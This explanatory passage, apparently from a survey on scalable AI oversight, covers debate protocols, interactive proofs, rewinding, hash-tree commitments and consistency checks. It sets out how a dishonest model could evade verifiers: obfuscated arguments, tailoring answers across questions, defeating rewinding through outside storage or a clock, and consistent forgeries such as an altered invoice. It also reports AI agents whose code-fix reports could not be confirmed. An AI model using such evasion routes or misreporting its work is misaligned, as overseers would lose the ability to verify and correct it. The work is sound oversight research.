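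In formal logic, a false claim can be split into many claims so that the one error is hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is wrong, and otherwise her second is. She can split each of these claims in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. Bob may be certain that F is false, but if he has to guess which claim to attack, he will be right about 0.1% of the time.

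The same trick works with numbers that are hard to factor. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a computer can quickly show is not prime, although nobody knows its factors. Alice could claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and assert that each range contains none. At most two of these assertions are false, and finding a false one would mean locating a factor. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which they couldn't tell apart from honest ones.

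An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters, and a dishonest opponent can reply that some step is probably wrong without saying which. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step she checks in a flawed one. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe, the widest disagreement over a single step was between nearly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

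Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument can be trusted only if a random search would expose its flaws. Either the argument must be small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or it must take many flaws to make the argument wrong. An argument of the second kind is robust in the sense that Chen and colleagues later defined. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough.

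*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about extensions of doubly-efficient debate, explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. He multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer, so he can expose the copy if it bluffs. This works only if he can make up problems that look just like the real ones but contain a hidden solution. The post gives a cryptographic puzzle for which this is too hard. A reader asked why the copy couldn't say that it doesn't know. The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the made-up problem and the real one were equally hard, and that nobody had found a useful way to state that condition formally.

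### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice states her answer, Bob gives a probability for it, and they repeat the following steps.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
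2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
3. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure for the current claim, Alice wins the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and it becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

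Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that the ten cannot all be true. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so she breaks even on average. Bob has to give probabilities for combinations as well as for single subclaims, because if the subclaims were independent, all ten would be true with 35% probability, which would contradict his view that the main claim is false.

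A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can insist that exactly one is false and again give each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. His error can shrink tenfold again in the next round, and after several rounds Alice gains almost nothing by pointing it out.

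Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Alice's argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. When ten true subclaims are all essential, ρ is 10. For the vote of 700 to 300, ρ is 3.5. Changing 200 of the 700 majority votes at random gives each a 2/7 chance of being wrong and always removes the majority, so the conclusion changes with probability 1, which is 3.5 times 2/7. In the paper's own example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and ρ is 4.

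Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice can win back her earlier losses once Bob faces a human judgement. Stability also speeds up training. With 12 subclaims per round and six rounds, a debater who picked subclaims at random would reach a single flaw about once in three million debates. If ρ is 4, training needs on the order of 4^6, or 4,096, debates to get a useful signal. The guarantee still requires few subclaims per round, because the limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 69 billion when q is 12.

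The stability assumption excludes correct arguments whose conclusion depends delicately on many subclaims, such as a long chain of steps that must all hold. If Alice knows only arguments of this kind, she loses on average even when she is right. She needs only one stable argument, but she must be able to answer every subclaim in it. An honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice when her argument is unstable, so wrongly assuming stability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. In the single-prover protocol, however, safety depends on robustness, so a verifier who wrongly believes that a computation is robust may accept a false claim.

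Even with a stable argument, the guarantee covers Alice's answers on average, so she could still lie about a few important questions. The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

### Which tasks are robust

Answers that combine many pieces of evidence are more likely to survive a few wrong steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must exclude those with clear methodological flaws. If 50 studies of similar size mostly agree, misjudging two or three will hardly change the result. But one very large study or the choice of statistical method could decide it.

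Software is less promising because one harmful line can ruin an otherwise sound program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model proposing a large change to a program could supply many tests, which together make a strong case even if the reviewer doubts each one. This makes the argument for the program more stable, but a fault that no test covers can still go unnoticed. An error in one essential step can likewise ruin a mathematical proof. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims formally in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and use probabilities only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

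Chen and colleagues think that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This makes each step more reliable, but it doesn't help with a long list of essential steps. Suppose 11 experts judge each of the contract's 1,024 passages, and all of them reject one passage. To hide the rejection, a prover has to falsify six of 11,264 verdicts, or about 0.05%. With one expert per passage, it had to falsify one verdict in 1,024, or about 0.1%, so the extra experts roughly halve the share of verdicts it has to falsify.

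If a task has N essential steps and the verifier collects many judgements on each, a prover can succeed by falsifying about one answer in 2N. Under the rule of 2/ε checks, the verifier then needs about 4N judgements, more than the N needed to ask about every step once.

Redundancy also can't remove errors that all the judges share. If 11 experts each get 10% of questions wrong, their majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all miss the same questions. Rephrasing a question helps only when the wording caused the mistake. The protocol can't detect a shared error because the verifier compares the prover's answers with the judges' answers, not with the truth. A model that knew which questions people get wrong could build its argument on those errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems that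 future protocols should address.

Nobody has yet established which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, and Chen and colleagues name this as a question for experiments. Adding random errors and seeing whether the result changes would be a poor test of robustness. Flipping a random 40% of the votes in the 700 to 300 split leaves a majority of about 540 to 460, but a prover that chooses which votes to change can erase the majority by flipping 20%.

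The verifier must also have a description of the computation, even if she could never run it herself. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a model's work on a task for which nobody can write such a description.

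## How to hold a model to one encoded answer

A PCP is a fixed string, and its guarantee depends on the prover writing that string before the verifier chooses what to read. An AI model normally answers questions, and it can tailor each answer to the earlier questions.

Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so any written colouring of them in three colours gives both sides of at least one of their six borders the same colour. If someone claims such a colouring is valid, checking one border at random exposes the lie with probability at least 1/6, and 26 random checks give a 99% chance. Now suppose the verifier has no written colouring and asks a model about one border at a time. The model can answer red for Belgium and blue for France, then red for France and blue for Germany. If each answer contains two different colours, every check passes, however many she makes.

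With only four countries, the verifier would soon notice that France had changed colour. But on a map with a million borders, 100 random borders rarely share a country, and when two of them do, a model that has access to its earlier answers can repeat the colour it gave. Asking about single countries doesn't help either, because after answering red for Belgium, the model only has to give a different colour for France.

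*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a single model that remembers the conversation. Because the model's answers can steer later questions, the limit on each check's error must hold after any conversation. The paper also allows for the person's mistakes. Suppose a check passes a false claim at most 80% of the time, and the person carries it out wrongly at most 5% of the time. A false claim then survives one round with probability at most 85%, and all 20 rounds with probability at most about 4%. But a false claim can pass the border check 100% of the time, so extra rounds don't help. The verifier needs some way to make the model answer as if it were reading from a string written in advance.

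### Separate provers

The oldest way to hold a model to one encoded answer is to add a second prover, an idea Ben-Or and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. The two provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin. Two isolated copies of the same model would qualify, since the theory allows for any plan they share.

On the map, the verifier picks a random border and asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries it separates. She asks the second prover for the colour of one of them, chosen at random. She rejects if the first prover's two colours are the same or if the provers give different colours for the country she asked both about.

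The second prover receives only the name of one country, so its possible answers form a fixed colouring, in which at least one border has the same colour on both sides. If the verifier picks that border, the first prover must give two different colours, at least one of which differs from the second prover's. The verifier has at least an even chance of asking the second prover about a country where the two answers differ. The liars therefore fail at least one round in 12 on average, half the rate for a written colouring, and the verifier needs 53 rounds for a 99% chance of catching them.

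Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove a general rule for this arrangement in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. If the verifier asks the first prover q questions and repeats a random one to the second, she keeps at least 1/q of the chance of rejection she would have against fixed answers. With 100 questions, a 99% chance could fall to about 1%, and she would have to repeat the whole protocol hundreds of times to get back to 99%.

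### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and Christiano brought the same kind of isolation to debate in 2020. In their method, called cross-examination, one debater may question a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate and quote the reply to the judge. The copy has no access to later parts of the debate. UK AISI's research agenda includes cross-examination among its alternative debate protocols.

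The method was meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous words. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If its opponent challenges the first count, it lists 2, 3 and 5, and if its opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct under some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice.

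The honest debater can ask a copy whether 5 belongs to the second range. If the copy says no, only 7 is left in that range, and the second statement is false. If the copy puts 5 in both ranges, the ranges overlap and adding the two counts is a mistake. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

In theory, cross-examination lets debate go beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The questions can hold a debater to a solution that nobody could write out in full, and this works with any oracle. But one debater still has to be honest, and the proof assumes that this debater knows how copies of the opponent will answer. Barnes and Christiano also thought a debater might get around the method by being evasive.

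### Committing with a hash tree

A single prover can use cryptography to commit itself to a string. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, for example 256 bits long. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Suppose the proof has 2^20 symbols, or about a million. The prover hashes every symbol, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash is left. It sends this last hash, the root of this tree of hashes, before the verifier chooses any positions. When she asks for a symbol, the prover sends it along with the 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes) she needs to recompute the root. To change the symbol without changing the root, the prover would have to find two different texts with the same hash.

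In Chen and colleagues' cryptographic protocol, the hash is the root of such a tree. They trace the approach to Kilian and Silvio Micali.

The commitment is sound only against provers with limited computing power. There are far more possible texts than 256-bit hashes, so some texts share a hash, and a prover that could find such texts could again choose its answer after hearing the question. Guan and colleagues doubt that AI oversight should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, which AI systems are now challenging. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about the minimum time needed to solve logical formulas. Further work, also under review, builds on those claimed results to attack elliptic-curve cryptography. Hash trees don't use elliptic curves, but nobody has proved them secure either.

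### Restoring the model before each question

Anyone who runs an AI model on their own machine can save its state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to remove the model's memory of earlier questions. In their "rewindable interactive proof", the verifier may return the prover to any earlier point in the conversation and continue from there.

In the map example, the verifier tells the model to choose a colouring and saves its state. She asks for the colour of Belgium, restores the saved state and asks for the colour of France. The restored model has no record of the question about Belgium, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the new question. Even if a dishonest model never chose a colouring, the replies it would give from the saved state to the four possible questions form one, and at least one border in that colouring fails. Checking a random border therefore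 catches the model with probability at least 1/6, just as if it had written the colouring down.

She has to restore the state before asking about each country. If she restored it only before asking about each border, the model could answer "red and blue" every time. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the saved state must include the random numbers it will use, so that the same question always gets the same reply.

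The same reasoning works for proofs of any length, and unlike using a second prover, rewinding does not weaken soundness. Any protocol for separate provers also works with one rewound prover, because the verifier can return the prover to its starting state before each conversation.

### Proofs in instalments

Rewinding a model would help little if the honest proof were as long as the sum-check PCP described earlier, which has about 10^32 polynomials.

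An interactive oracle proof (IOP) is an interactive version of a PCP that can be far shorter. The prover fixes one long string, the verifier sends a random choice, and the prover's next string has to handle only that choice instead of every possible one. The verifier reads a few symbols of each string. In the sum-check example, the prover would write only six polynomials besides the encoded table.

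Guan and colleagues build an IOP for computations that consult an oracle, such as a human expert.

1. The prover runs the computation and records every answer from the oracle and the result of every step. This record is called the witness.
2. It encodes the witness with an error-correcting code. The codeword is the first string of the proof.
3. The prover and verifier run a standard IOP to establish that this string is close to the encoding of a consistent record, in which the steps follow from the listed answers and lead to the claimed output.
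4. The verifier picks some of the oracle's answers at random. With the prover's help, she recovers each one from the codeword, together with the question it belongs to.
5. She puts those questions to the oracle herself and rejects if any answer differs.

In the rewindable version, the prover keeps the strings to itself. To read a symbol, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after it fixed the relevant string and asks for that symbol alone. The replies the prover would give from that state, one for each position, form a fixed string, so it can do no better than a prover that had written the string out.

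The encoding ensures that steps 3 and 4 concern the same record, because the first string can be close to only one codeword. Without the encoding, a prover could use false answers in the calculation and show the verifier true ones.

The prover first states the values the verifier wants to recover. The verifier multiplies each by a random number and adds the results, so any false value almost certainly makes the total wrong. The sum-check protocol then reduces checking the total to checking a single value of the witness's low-degree extension, which she can do by reading a small part of the codeword.

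The record contains the questions as well as the answers, so the verifier doesn't have to work back through levels of dependent questions, which she had to do in Chen and colleagues' protocol without cryptography.

### What the protocol guarantees

The computation only has to be ε-robust on the given input. Chen and colleagues' definition required robustness on every possible input, which ruled out a plain majority vote. Under this weaker requirement, a majority vote qualifies if its margin on the given input is wide.

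If the claimed output is false, the prover can escape in three ways, and the proof limits each of them:

- the IOP accepts a string that doesn't encode a consistent record, with probability at most 1/12;
- the verifier recovers a wrong value from the codeword, with probability at most 1/12;
- all the answers she samples happen to be true, with probability at most 1/6.

Together these give at most 1/3. Keeping the last figure below 1/6 takes about 1.8/ε questions to the oracle, or 18 if ε is 10%. Running the protocol 26 times then takes 468 questions and lowers the chance of accepting a false output to less than one in a trillion.

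These limits hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover always passes, and its work grows in proportion to the length of the computation. The verifier must read a description of the computation once but can reuse this preparation for every later input. After that, her work depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that learns to use hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. If this decision can be written as a robust computation with questions for a legal expert, the number of questions depends on how robust the decision is and doesn't grow with the length of the records. The verifier's computer still has to go through the records.

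### Seventy-six questions about a handwritten digit

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an oracle modelled on the judge in Irving, Christiano and Amodei's debate experiment. This is a small neural network that tries to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, using only six pixels of each image. It identifies the digit correctly in about 59.4% of random six-pixel views.

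The oracle receives a view and a digit, and answers yes if the network classifies the view as that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random views of one image and outputs whether more than half of the answers are yes. The researchers kept the first 50 test images for which 256 views gave the correct digit with a robustness of at least 1/8. They then increased the number of views in stages to 2^26, about 67 million.

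The table gives median results. The last two columns compare the verifier's and the prover's running times with the time needed to evaluate the computation directly.

| Views | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2^14 | 75 | 3.73 microseconds | 172 times | 237 times |
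| 2^20 | 76 | 238 microseconds | 3.97 times | 64.8 times |
| 2^22 | 76 | 953 microseconds | 1.17 times | 60.9 times |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39 times | 59.2 times |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 58.8 times |

The number of questions hardly changes because it depends only on robustness. The researchers wanted a false claim to pass with probability at most 2^−40, about one in a trillion, in a single run. They allowed 2^−41 of this for the chance that every sampled answer is true, so the number of questions t has to satisfy

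(1 − ε)^t ≤ 2^−41.

For ε = 0.31, the formula gives t ≥ 28.42/0.371 = 76.6, or 77 questions. The median robustness at each size was between 0.30, which requires 80 questions, and 0.32, which requires 74.

The selected images were also easy. With a majority vote, a robustness of 0.31 means that 31% of the answers would have to change before the correct digit lost its majority, so about 81% of the views must have given that digit. An image with the network's average accuracy of 59.4% would have a robustness of only about 0.094, and the verifier would need 288 questions.

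### The cost of honest encoding

At the largest sizes, the honest prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. The ratio is this high because direct evaluation was unusually fast in this experiment. The researchers had computed the network's answers in advance, so each question to the oracle was a table lookup that took less than a billionth of a second. Even with 67 million views, the prover needed only about 0.9 seconds.

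If each answer took a model one millisecond instead, direct evaluation would take about 19 hours, and the encoding would add less than a second. The verifier would also save much more time. If an expert needed one minute for each answer, the 80 questions would take an hour and 20 minutes, while all 67 million would take about 128 years without a break.

With table lookups, the verifier became faster than direct evaluation only at about seven million views. The program uses a simpler layout than the theorem. It arranges the encoded witness in a grid and the verifier reads 64 whole columns, so her time grows with the square root of the witness's length, whereas in the theorem it grows only with a power of that length's logarithm.

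A second experiment compared rewinding with hash trees on an ordinary computation that has no oracle. Flock, a recent proof system for batches of calculations with the widely used hash function BLAKE3, starts from an IOP and commits to each string with a hash tree. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's IOP, removed the hash trees and restored the prover before each reading. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster on batches of 256 to about a million calculations. The largest batch took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

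Part of the gain comes from not hashing the strings. A prover that uses a hash tree must also compute every string in full, because the root depends on all of it. A rewound prover can wait to compute parts of a string until the verifier asks for them.

The rest comes from a lower security setting. Flock's proofs don't need a conversation, because hashes supply the random choices that a verifier would otherwise make. A dishonest prover can therefore try proofs in private until one passes, and at Flock's default setting this takes about 2^128 units of work. A rewound prover gets one attempt in front of the verifier, so a 2^−40 chance of cheating successfully is low enough. The comparison is fair if the verifier controls the prover's machine, but it doesn't show that rewinding is faster at equal security settings.

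### What the experiments leave out

In both experiments, the prover was an ordinary program that followed the protocol, so the results measure the resources the protocol uses. The protection against lies comes from the mathematical proof and its assumptions.

The verifier didn't need a prover for the digit task. She could have asked the oracle about random views herself and taken the majority answer. With a robustness of 0.31, about 115 views would have kept her chance of an error below one in a trillion. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the protocol is needed when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers. Their test computations did neither. The views were also random, whereas the debaters in the original experiment chose which pixels to reveal.

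The researchers calculated each vote's robustness from all the answers, which a verifier couldn't do in practice. If she asked 76 questions because she believed ε was 0.31 when it was really 0.01, a prover could falsify slightly more than 1% of the answers and still pass all 76 checks about 47% of the time.

The resource figures also leave out the work of saving and restoring the prover. With a real model, the verifier has to restore the model before every reading, and each restore copies its state. If the state filled 10 gigabytes, 1,000 restores would copy 10 terabytes.

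Rewinding fails completely if the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. Suppose the model can write to a file outside the saved state. After calling Belgium red, it records that answer in the file. When the verifier restores the model and asks about France, the model reads the file and names another colour, so every check passes again.

Even a clock could let the model pass the border checks without keeping to one coloring. If the model can tell from the clock whether it is answering the first or second question about a border, it can always say red to the first and blue to the second, without knowing which country the other question was about. The verifier could catch this by sometimes asking about the same country twice, or prevent it by restoring the clock along with everything else between questions.

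Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose entire state the verifier can save and restore. This is harder with an agent that uses the internet, because the verifier can't restore a website where the agent has left a message.

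## Consistent answers that are false

Rewinding, hash trees and separate provers can hold a model to one encoded answer, but that answer may still be false. The tester for a locally testable code accepts every codeword, whether or not its message is true. If the true message is 001 and the model writes the Hadamard codeword of 101, all 64 linearity tests still pass.

A verifier who already knows that the first bit is 0 can look it up by self-correction, find a 1 and reject. This is a reference check, a comparison of one answer with a truth known independently of the prover. If she knows only the second bit, she can't tell the two messages apart this way, because both have a 0 there.

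In a PCP, the equation test ties the encoding to the claim, and the verifier has all the equations. Nobody has a complete list of equations that true answers about the world must satisfy, so those answers have to be compared with known facts instead.

Encoding the answers makes such comparisons more likely to find a lie only if the verifier knows the true value at a random position of the codeword, and that value combines about half of the true answers.

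A bank could supply something similar for a model's list of 1,000 payments. An auditor tosses a coin for each payment, asks the bank for the total of those that came up heads, and compares it with the total for the same payments on the model's list. If one payment on the list is false, the two totals differ half of the time, so seven rounds with new coin tosses expose the lie with probability above 99%. This works because the bank already has every correct answer.

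### Ten answers about a forged invoice

Suppose a company buys 40 chairs, but the model that keeps its accounts changes the number on the invoice to 60, and the company pays for 60. An auditor then asks the model ten questions.

| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chairs delivered | 60 | 40 |
| 2. Price per chair | £150 | £150 |
| 3. Price before tax | £9,000 | £6,000 |
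| 4. Tax at 20% | £1,800 | £1,200 |
| 5. Total owed | £10,800 | £7,200 |
| 6. Amount paid | £10,800 | £10,800 |
| 7. Delivery date | 3 March | 3 March |
| 8. Payment due, 30 days later | 2 April | 2 April |
| 9. Chairs in the storeroom before delivery | 25 | 25 |
| 10. Chairs in the storeroom after delivery | 85 | 65 |

Six relations link these answers. The number of chairs times the price per chair gives the cost before tax, which determines the tax, and the two add up to the total owed. The amount paid should equal that total, the due date should be 30 days after delivery, and the storeroom should have gained as many chairs as the supplier delivered. The model's answers satisfy all six relations, but the correct answers break one because the company paid more than it owed. An auditor who checked only consistency would therefore prefer the forged answers.

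Many outside facts wouldn't help her. The bank statement confirms the amount paid, and the supplier's catalogue confirms the price. But if she counts the chairs in the storeroom and finds 65 instead of 85, she has exposed the forgery.

If the model had predicted the count, it could have answered that the storeroom held five chairs before the delivery. Five plus 60 is 65, which would have matched the count. The auditor should therefore choose her reference checks at random after the model has answered. Five of the ten answers are false in either version, so one random check exposes the forgery with probability 1/2, and three different checks do so with probability 11/12.

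The model could also tell a much smaller lie by saying that the company paid £7,200 and answering everything else correctly. All six relations would hold, only one answer in ten would be false, and of these ten facts only the amount on the bank statement would expose it. The amount paid appears in just one relation, so the false figure has to satisfy only that one.

### Consistency tests on language models

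Consistency tests are useful for models whose answers people can't judge, because nobody needs to know the correct answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe the general form of these tests, in which questions are related in a known way, so their correct answers must be related too. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

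Their main experiment used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position can't change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, tried seven rotations and reflections of each, and recorded the largest difference in rating. The difference was above 0.25 for 0.6% of positions and above 0.5 for 0.09%. At the 0.09% rate, a tester would need 5,115 random positions for a 99% chance of finding an error that large.

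Another test compared Leela's ratings of a position before and after its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% once Black made that move.

A search program that looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, whereas random checks are enough with a PCP. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

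Fluri and colleagues also tested language models. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse in some later years, which is impossible. When GPT-3.5-turbo decided on bail, adding crimes to a suspect's criminal history sometimes made the model more likely to grant it.

The researchers suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But a capable model may be able to work out what a false answer implies and adjust its other answers to match. Answers can also be consistent without being informative. For example, an engine that called every position a draw would pass all the chess tests.

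A forecaster's inconsistency can be measured by the profit a trader is certain to make by betting against it. If the forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can sell it a £1 bet on each for 60p, collect £1.20 and pay out only £1. Among ordinary forecasting models, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. But a forecaster that gives the eventual loser 95% and the winner 5% is perfectly consistent and offers the trader no certain profit.

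Newer tests apply other rules of probability. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) describes a test for AI agents that revise a probability after seeing evidence and other agents' estimates. The agent also gets the same question about the opposite claim, with each probability p replaced by 1 − p, and its two revised answers should add up to 1. An agent that always answered 50% would pass. The paper distinguishes this kind of consistency from calibration, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

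*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* checks whether a model's estimate for a whole population equals the weighted average of its estimates for the groups within it. Models often failed this check. The weighted averages were more accurate than the direct estimates for the whole population, so the models had relevant information that they didn't reliably use when estimating directly.

### When every pair of claims agrees

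Fact-checking systems often examine claims singly or in pairs. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such checks can't establish that a whole set of claims is consistent. The construction is a version of the map problem. Suppose a model outputs six statements about a map in three colours, one for each border between Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, and each states that the two countries sharing that border have different colours. Any five of these statements can be true together, so every pair passes, but the six can't all be true.

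The same happens with 99 colours and 100 countries that all border one another. Leaving out any one of the 4,950 statements makes the rest consistent.

A contradiction can also depend on many answers together. Suppose 1,000 people sit in a circle after a yes-or-no vote, and the model labels each pair of neighbours as having voted the same way or differently. Going once round the circle leads back to the first person's vote, so the number of "differently" labels must be even. If it is odd, the labels contradict one another, but any 999 of them are consistent, so a checker who reads all but one can't tell whether there is a contradiction.

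He and colleagues look for minimal inconsistent sets, groups of claims that can't all be true but become consistent when any one claim is removed. The six statements about borders form such a set. Their method, QXR, uses a language model to judge consistency.

1. Ask the judge whether the whole set of claims is consistent.
2. If it isn't, split the set and test the parts to narrow down the conflict. If the conflict needs claims from both parts, keep one part as background while reducing the other. Continue until a minimal inconsistent set is left.
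3. Delete at least one of its claims and return to step 1.

With a perfect judge, finding a conflict among k of N claims takes a number of questions proportional to k log N. For two conflicting claims among 30, k log N is about ten, while comparing every pair would take 435 questions.

The researchers built sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking collections and compared QXR with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset. On VitaminC, a collection based on small edits to Wikipedia, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 97% of the claims it should have kept when it used QXR, and 57% when asked directly. On FEVER, where the contradictions are often easier to spot, asking the same model directly worked slightly better, keeping 98% of those claims compared with 96% for QXR.

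These scores don't measure whether the remaining claims are true. Each planted contradiction in the VitaminC sets is a pair of claims, and deleting either one restores consistency. The scoring treats equally small repairs as equally good, so a method could keep the false claim from every pair and still get a perfect score. The paper warns against equating consistency with truth, because deleting claims may remove valid minority evidence. Since each conflict involves only two claims, the VitaminC results also don't show how well QXR would find a contradiction like the one on the map.

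### Probabilities that fit no single distribution

Probabilities can contradict one another even when each looks reasonable. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a train is late when it rains and a 20% chance when it is dry. It also gives a 50% chance that it rained if the train was late, and the same chance if the train was on time. The first two answers imply that a late train is evidence of rain, while the last two imply that lateness and rain are independent. All four answers would be consistent if the model had given a 20% chance of rain when the train was on time.

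Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studies how hard such contradictions are to find. Write p(x|y) for the probability of x given y. For any two values of x and any two of y, consistent answers must satisfy

p(x₁|y₁) p(y₁|x₂) p(x₂|y₂) p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁) p(x₁|y₂) p(y₂|x₂) p(x₂|y₁).

In the train example, with rain as x₁ and a late train as y₁, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.1. If no probability is zero and the equation holds for every such choice of values, all the answers fit one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of x and y. So two values of x and two of y are enough to prove any contradiction, and a verifier can confirm it from eight probabilities.

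Finding those four values may be infeasible. If x and y each consist of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about 3 × 10^23 sets of four to try. Emerson proves that deciding whether all of them pass is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables, and nobody expects a fast general method for that problem.

The proof turns a formula into two sets of conditional probabilities that contradict each other exactly when some setting makes the formula false. Suppose the formula has 20 variables and is false for only one of its million or so settings. In this construction, only about one in 275 billion sets of four then breaks the equation. A verifier who tried random sets of four would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

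Zero probabilities make the problem even harder. In an example by Arnold and Gokhale with three values of x and three of y, the answers imply that the first x is twice as likely as the second, the second twice as likely as the third, and the third twice as likely as the first. This is impossible, but every set of four passes because zeros make both sides of the equation zero. Such contradictions can involve very long loops, and finding them is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

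An interactive proof could in principle establish that a neural network's probabilities are consistent, since every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof system. The honest prover might need enormous computing power, and the proof still wouldn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

Emerson concludes that probability models flexible enough for many uses and fast enough to run must sometimes be inconsistent. Honest models are therefore sometimes inconsistent too, as Freedman and Toni (2025) found when they tested language models on claims of uncertain truth. This makes a contradiction only weak evidence of a lie.

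### Checks against fixed records

Checking a report against what it describes can expose a false report that looks credible. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined all ten code fixes that AI agents in one auditing system had reported making. Eight of the reports gave enough detail to be rechecked, and for four of those, the check couldn't confirm the fix at the place in the code that the report named. Ten reports from one system are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

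A single check of this kind can show that a claim is false, but accepting a claim takes more evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, including that no speaker has overlapping sessions. She then draws requirements at random and compares the entries the model cites with the original records. If the speaker Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15, the schedule fails the overlap check regardless of the model's answers.

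The organiser may also want to follow up on suspicious answers, but then the model could steer her towards harmless parts of the schedule. The protocol therefore has her make a random reference check with a fixed probability λ in each round, chosen beforehand, and lets her ask what she likes the rest of the time. Suppose a reference check catches a false claim with probability at least ρ, and she carries out each check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

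1 − cλρ.

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by this number after each passed check. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it as soon as any check fails. The paper proves that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

The formula pessimistically assumes that a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake. But c has to hold even when the model words its answers to confuse her. Someone has to justify its value separately for each task, and a person's average accuracy on ordinary answers may be too high to use.

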